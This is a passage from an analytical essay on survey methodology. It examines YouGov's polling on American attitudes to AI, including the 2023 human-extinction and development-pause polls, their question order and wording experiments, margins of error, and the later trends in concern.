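Later research suggests that the ignorability assumption was a large part of the problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of 60,000 adults from YouGov's panel. The survey's final weights use the actual election result, which hides any earlier error, so Chooi looked at the matched sample before weighting. That sample understated Trump's support in every state, with a typical error of 13 points. The typical error was still 12 points among people whom public records confirmed as voters.

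Chooi used a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the survey and voting for Trump, f is the fraction of the population that the survey reached, and σ is the spread of the answers, about 0.5 in a close race. If Trump voters are as likely as anyone else to take part, ρ is zero and so is the error. Chooi found an average of −0.0044, which looks negligible. But the Texas sample had 4,222 people in a state where 11.4 million voted, so the square root comes to about 52. With the average correlation, the error would be

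−0.0044 × 52 × 0.5 ≈ −0.11,

or 11 points too low for Trump. By Chooi's calculation, the Texas sample was about as informative on Trump's vote as a random sample of 19 people. These figures include respondents who didn't vote, which makes matching look worse than it is. With confirmed voters only, the correlation was −0.0030.

Shaw had described the same problem from a pollster's perspective. He said pollsters were reaching enough Republicans but not the right ones, so matching on party can't solve the problem.

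YouGov's published estimate understated Trump's national share by only about 3 points, so the adjustments made after matching probably correct much of the error. Pollsters can weight people by how they voted last time because official results give the correct proportions, but they have no such benchmark for what people think of AI.

### AI enters the polls

YouGov was asking about AI before Bialik arrived. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) charts results going back to January 2021, when YouGov asked working adults how worried they were that their work could be automated in their lifetime. YouGov repeats this question twice a year, along with one about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Few other pollsters have asked the same questions about AI for so long.

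OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development drew more news coverage to AI in March 2023. YouGov's polls on AI and human extinction followed in April. Over the next three years, Bialik's name appeared mostly in the contributor credits of colleagues' AI articles. The credits don't specify what he did, which could have been anything from drafting questions to checking figures.

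One such article reports a survey of 1,073 adult citizens that YouGov ran on March 14–18, 2024. The most common feeling about AI was caution (54%), while 29% were curious and 22% were scared. Sixty-two percent had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and 45% had little or no trust in it to give accurate information. More people expected AI to have a negative effect on society (42%) than on their own life (27%). Thirty-one percent said AI was making their life easier, and 13% said harder.

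In YouGov's (2025) survey of 1,112 people on June 27–30, 2025, the share with little or no trust in AI's accuracy had risen to 50%. About a third of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, and 51% of these users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all respondents. Among workers, 31% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024. But the share worried about losing their own job or hours had stayed at about 35% for two years.

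The third article covers technology in general. YouGov surveyed 2,177 people between February 18 and March 1, 2026, and found that 43% thought AI's effect on society had been negative, while 29% thought it had been positive. Social media was the only technology with a higher negative rating, at 53%, while 77% rated the effect of computers as positive. Respondents again rated AI's effect on their own lives more favorably, with 30% calling it positive and 26% negative. Ninety percent trusted themselves to use technology responsibly, but only 57% trusted people in general to do so.

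These articles and the earlier results they cite give seven readings of how many Americans see AI's effect on society as negative:

| Survey | What people rated | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI's current effect, among other technologies | 35% |
| March 2024 | AI's future effect | 42% |
| December 2024 | AI's future effect | 34% |
| March 2025 | AI's future effect | 40% |
| April 2025 | AI's future effect | 41% |
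| June 2025 | AI's future effect | 47% |
| February–March 2026 | AI's effect so far, among other technologies | 43% |

The 2025 article describes a steady increase from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, which is too large to be chance, but it leaves out the 42% from March 2024. The March 2024 and June 2025 surveys each had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is larger than the rise from 42% to 47%. Americans may have become more negative during 2025, or the December poll may have been unusually low.

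The 2026 figure also doesn't show that opinion has improved since June 2025. That survey was about the effects AI has had, and people can think AI has done little harm so far but expect it to do more. The 2024 article has the same weakness where it compares its 42% with the 35% from 2023.

The panel itself may also affect the results. YouGov argues that internet access is now so common that people online hold much the same views as everyone else. That may be true of most political questions, but people who take online surveys for points probably use AI more than others do, and YouGov's listed weights for these surveys do not include technology use. In the June 2025 survey, 32% used AI weekly and 27% of them expected a negative effect. For the total to reach 47%, about 56% of everyone else must have expected one. If the true share of weekly users were 22%, the total would be

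0.22 × 27 + 0.78 × 56 ≈ 50%.

That would be a modest error, but it would make the public look less worried than it is.

AI is also a practical problem for YouGov. *Reality Report* (Shakespeare, 2026) lists AI-assisted answers among the kinds of fraud that survey firms must now catch. Shakespeare, YouGov's co-founder and chief executive, reports that the company's own comparison of 12 panel providers found fraud rates as high as 16%, against 0.6% for YouGov. The company also sells AI products, including an automated interviewer and "AI twins" that answer clients' questions, so it has a stake in the technology its editors ask the public about.

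### Who covers AI

There seems to have been no public announcement that AI had become part of Bialik's job. His profile lists politics and data science in his title and mentions no other beat. His colleague Taylor Orth, a sociologist and YouGov's director of survey data journalism, covers "news, politics, technology, and society," according to the company's profile. Orth and Bialik share the contributor credit on the 2024 and 2025 articles.

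Bialik and Orth also overlap on the Economist/YouGov poll, where AI has become a subject too. Both profiles list the August 21–24, 2026 edition, which had data centers in its headline. Data centers were a political issue by then, and local measures to restrict their construction were on ballots that November. Orth's profile, but not Bialik's, also lists an edition from late November that included a question about the AI chipmaker Nvidia.

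YouGov also asks about AI outside these articles. *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) was one of its Daily Questions on November 5, two days after the midterms. Visitors to the website can also answer these questions, but YouGov counts only panel members who answer as part of a regular survey.

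## The April 2023 polls on AI and human extinction

In late March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in work on some large AI systems. On April 3 YouGov put three questions about AI to 20,810 American adults. It first asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. It then described the letter and asked whether people would support a six-month pause. YouGov (2023) found that 69% would, 41% of them strongly, while 13% were opposed and 18% were unsure. Finally, it asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth." According to YouGov (2023), 46% were concerned, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

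A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the problem was the questions rather than chance. The pause question cited only people who wanted a pause and repeated their warning of "profound risks to society and humanity," which may have raised support. Respondents answered the extinction question immediately afterward, with the warning fresh in their minds. That question also seemed to presuppose that AI could end humanity.

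YouGov ran a new poll on April 7–11 that incorporated some of the feedback from social media and the press, and published an article about both polls on April 14. Whether Bialik wrote the article is unconfirmed, so its arguments are best attributed to the company.

### The follow-up poll

The new poll had 1,000 respondents. YouGov's article lists these changes:

1. YouGov dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause question to after the extinction questions.
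2. It opened by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and how concerned people were about this, whatever the cause.
3. It asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and put the question about concern only to people who had not answered "impossible."
4. It asked about eight other possible causes as well, some of them taken from an earlier poll in which people had named causes in their own words.
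5. It interviewed adult citizens instead of all adults.

The result was almost identical. Eighteen percent were very concerned about AI ending the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. Another 10% thought it was impossible and were not asked how concerned they were, so the 46% amounts to about 51% of those who were asked.

This is good evidence that the pause question had not produced most of the concern in the April 3 poll. It is weaker evidence that question order made no difference, because YouGov changed so much at once. Taking out the warning about profound risks and removing the people who thought AI could not end humanity probably both lowered concern. But the new poll began with several questions about the end of humanity, which could have raised concern. These effects may have roughly canceled out. The follow-up also had a margin of error of about 3 points,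 so a small change could have gone unnoticed. To isolate the order effect, YouGov could have shown the same questions in two orders to randomly chosen halves of the sample.

### AI among nine causes

The longer list of nine possible causes of human extinction put the 46% in context. YouGov's article gives the share of respondents concerned about each cause and, for six of them, the share who thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity.

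| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| A pandemic | 53% | – |
| Climate change | 52% | – |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% | – |
| A global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth for concern but only seventh for likelihood, ahead of infertility and aliens. A quarter of Americans said aliens were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Probably fewer than that expect it, which is a reason for caution about the other results too.

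Before naming any cause, YouGov had asked about extinction in general, and 43% were concerned. That is less than the share concerned about AI, and much less than the share concerned about nuclear weapons. YouGov concluded that mentioning a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, and called this an example of the conjunction fallacy. People commit that fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Extinction by nuclear weapons is one way for extinction to happen, so

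P(extinction by nuclear weapons) ≤ P(extinction).

But this rule is about probabilities, and YouGov was comparing levels of concern. Someone who worries about extinction by nuclear weapons should arguably worry about extinction in general, but no law of probability requires it. People may find extinction too abstract to worry about until a question mentions nuclear weapons.

The likelihood answers make a better test. Seventy percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, while only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. Excluding the 19% who were unsure on the second question raises the 51% to 63%, still below 70%. This looks more like a conjunction fallacy, but the question about specific causes had no time limit, so a person could consistently expect nuclear war to end humanity, but not for 5,000 years. The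 million-year question would allow a fairer comparison, but the article does not include its result.

### What "concerned" measures

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, ran its own poll later that April and criticized the word "concerned." A respondent could take it to mean how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it, and the answers seem to mix all three. Human extinction would be about equally bad whatever caused it, so if people had considered only how bad it would be, the nine causes should have scored about the same. Instead, the share of people concerned ranged from 25% to 66%, although the people who called a cause impossible account for some of that spread. People didn't consider only likelihood either, since 62% thought an act of God likely to end humanity but just 42% were concerned about it.

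Age differences raise the same problem. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Age made no difference to concern about nuclear weapons and world war. YouGov thought young people were more concerned about extinction in general partly because they expected it sooner, but also that their concern was greater than this expectation explained. The gap between the two age groups was 33 points on concern (62% and 29%) but 17 points on whether humanity was likely to end within a decade (30% and 13%). But both ratios are a little over two to one, so these figures alone don't establish the extra concern. YouGov's stronger evidence is that the gap in expectations was narrower for periods longer than a decade.

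Rethink Priorities separated likelihood from worry. Its estimates, from 2,444 adults on the online survey pool Prolific, were much lower than YouGov's:

- 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.
- 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, while 42% picked nuclear war.
- 28% worried at least a fair amount in daily life about the negative effects of AI.

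These results are consistent with the 46% because the questions were different. "Moderately likely" within 50 years is a stricter test than "somewhat likely" at any time. A question that allows only one cause leaves out everyone who ranks AI second, however much it concerns them. The question about worry covered all of AI's negative effects, so even fewer people must have worried regularly about extinction. But Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worried about anything else, and 28% may not be low for a problem that hasn't affected most people's lives.

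Some people may also hide what they think for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction by AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Respondents might have been holding back, or might be bad at guessing what others think.

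The AIMS (AI, Morality, and Sentience) survey repeated YouGov's question and found more people concerned, at 51.5%. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes a main survey in 2023 that reused the questions from 2021 and a supplement with new ones. The YouGov question must therefore have been in the supplement, which 1,099 adults took between May and July. The 5.5-point difference from YouGov's result is more than chance would usually produce. The supplement had 111 questions, many of them about AI, and people who have answered many questions about AI may respond differently from people who have seen just two.

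Opt-in panels could distort all these comparisons. YouGov did not match the follow-up sample on how much people used AI. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. If 10 of every 100 respondents were frequent users standing in for people who never use AI, the total would be too high by

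0.10 × (63 − 37) = 2.6 points.

If the panel had too many AI users, the polls would therefore overstate how worried the public is about extinction. The effect on the question about AI and society would be the opposite. Both of YouGov's April polls could have had too many AI users, so their agreement can't rule out this bias.

### Three versions of the pause question

YouGov did run an experiment on the pause question, randomly giving each respondent in the follow-up poll one of three versions. The 2006 wiretapping poll in Bialik's column had used the same method.

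| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Original wording, with the letter's supporters only | 61% | 19% |
| Supporters and critics of the letter | 60% | 20% |

In the third version, critics replied that the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it tried.

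That was a stronger conclusion than the numbers allow. With 1,000 respondents, each version went to about 333 people. The margin of error on the difference between the first two versions is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points, and weighting widens it. The observed difference was 4 points, so mentioning the letter could have raised support by 11 points or lowered it by 3. In the wiretapping poll, the two versions differed by 7 points. An effect of that size could easily have escaped notice here. If YouGov had tried the three versions in the April 3 poll, each would have gone to about 6,900 people, and the margin would have been under 2 points.

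Supporters of a pause still outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every version of the question. That answers the most serious criticism, that the one-sided question had created the majority.

Support under the original wording fell from 69% on April 3 to 61% about a week later. The margin of error on this 8-point drop is a little over 5 points before weighting, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Opposition rose from 13% to 19%, while the share with no opinion barely changed. YouGov noted that it ran the April 3 poll shortly after the letter came out. Attention may have faded, or criticism of the letter may have reached more people, though a week is not long for opinion to shift that much.

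The question order had also changed, and people in the follow-up answered the pause question after rating nine ways humanity could end. That could have increased support for a pause, but comparison with nuclear weapons and world war may also have made AI seem less urgent. The follow-up also left out noncitizens, who are probably too few to account for much of the fall in support. These explanations are hard to separate, but support differed more between the two polls for the same wording than between different wordings within one poll.

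Rethink Priorities found lower support for a pause, with 51% in favor and 25% against. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, and that others disagreed. It thought this more neutral framing might explain the lower figure, but YouGov's balanced version still found 60% support. A more likely reason is that Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and YouGov did not. This doesn't explain the whole gap, since among people who took a side, support was 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 75% in YouGov's balanced version.

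People may not have had a firm view on a pause in particular. Anthis and colleagues report that 63% of Americans in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. A ban is far more drastic than a six-month pause on some kinds of development, but it got about as much support. Both figures probably reflect a general wish for caution. By September 2026, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

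### Concern since 2023

YouGov has kept asking how concerned people are that AI will end the human race.

| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% |

The November 2023 figure is from YouGov (2023), a survey of 1,989 adults. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the 36% from YouGov's late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults. Both 2025 figures are from a YouGov article that credits Bialik as a contributor. The latest figure is from YouGov (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens.

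For the 2026 survey, YouGov gave a margin of error of 3.8 points. The simple formula for a random sample gives 3.0. Weighting accounts for the difference, because unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one. The weights had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, so the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + 0.809²) ≈ 1.29,

and 3.0 × 1.29 is about 3.8. The difference between two such surveys has a margin of about 5.4 points. By that measure the fall to 36% was real, and so was the rise from 36% to 45%. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 only just clears the margin, and the 2 points since then could easily be chance.

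It is unclear whether concern has returned to its 2023 level, because the questions asked beforehand have changed. On April 3, 2023, people answered this question after two others. In 2026 it was the last of 30 published questions, and respondents had already considered deepfakes, surveillance, harmful weapons and who should decide on the use of deadly force. The surveys from late 2024 onward seem more alike, so the rise in concern since then is the more reliable finding.

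Politics may account for some of the change. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals made up a quarter of the public and nobody else had changed their minds, the increase among liberals would raise the share of the public who were concerned by almost 5 points.

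Other questions about AI and extinction have produced very different numbers, and they don't belong in the same series. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from early 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned when the question was about AI. Since AI is a technology, one might have expected the broader question to get at least as high a figure. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it goes in the same direction as in 2023, when specific causes also got higher figures than extinction in general.

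When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 16% chose robots or AI and 55% chose nuclear war. Only 2% chose an alien invasion, compared with the quarter who had rated one at least somewhat likely in 2023. People are more selective when they have to choose from a list than when they rate each item on it.

A Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults on October 23–27, 2025, asked about likelihood instead of concern. Android Central covered it under the headline *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. Anyone who overlooked the change of question would mistake this for a sharp rise from 43% in June. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival at 73% that September. A threat to survival is less severe than the end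 of the human race, because humanity can survive a threat.

Even people who think extinction is likely may not treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues.
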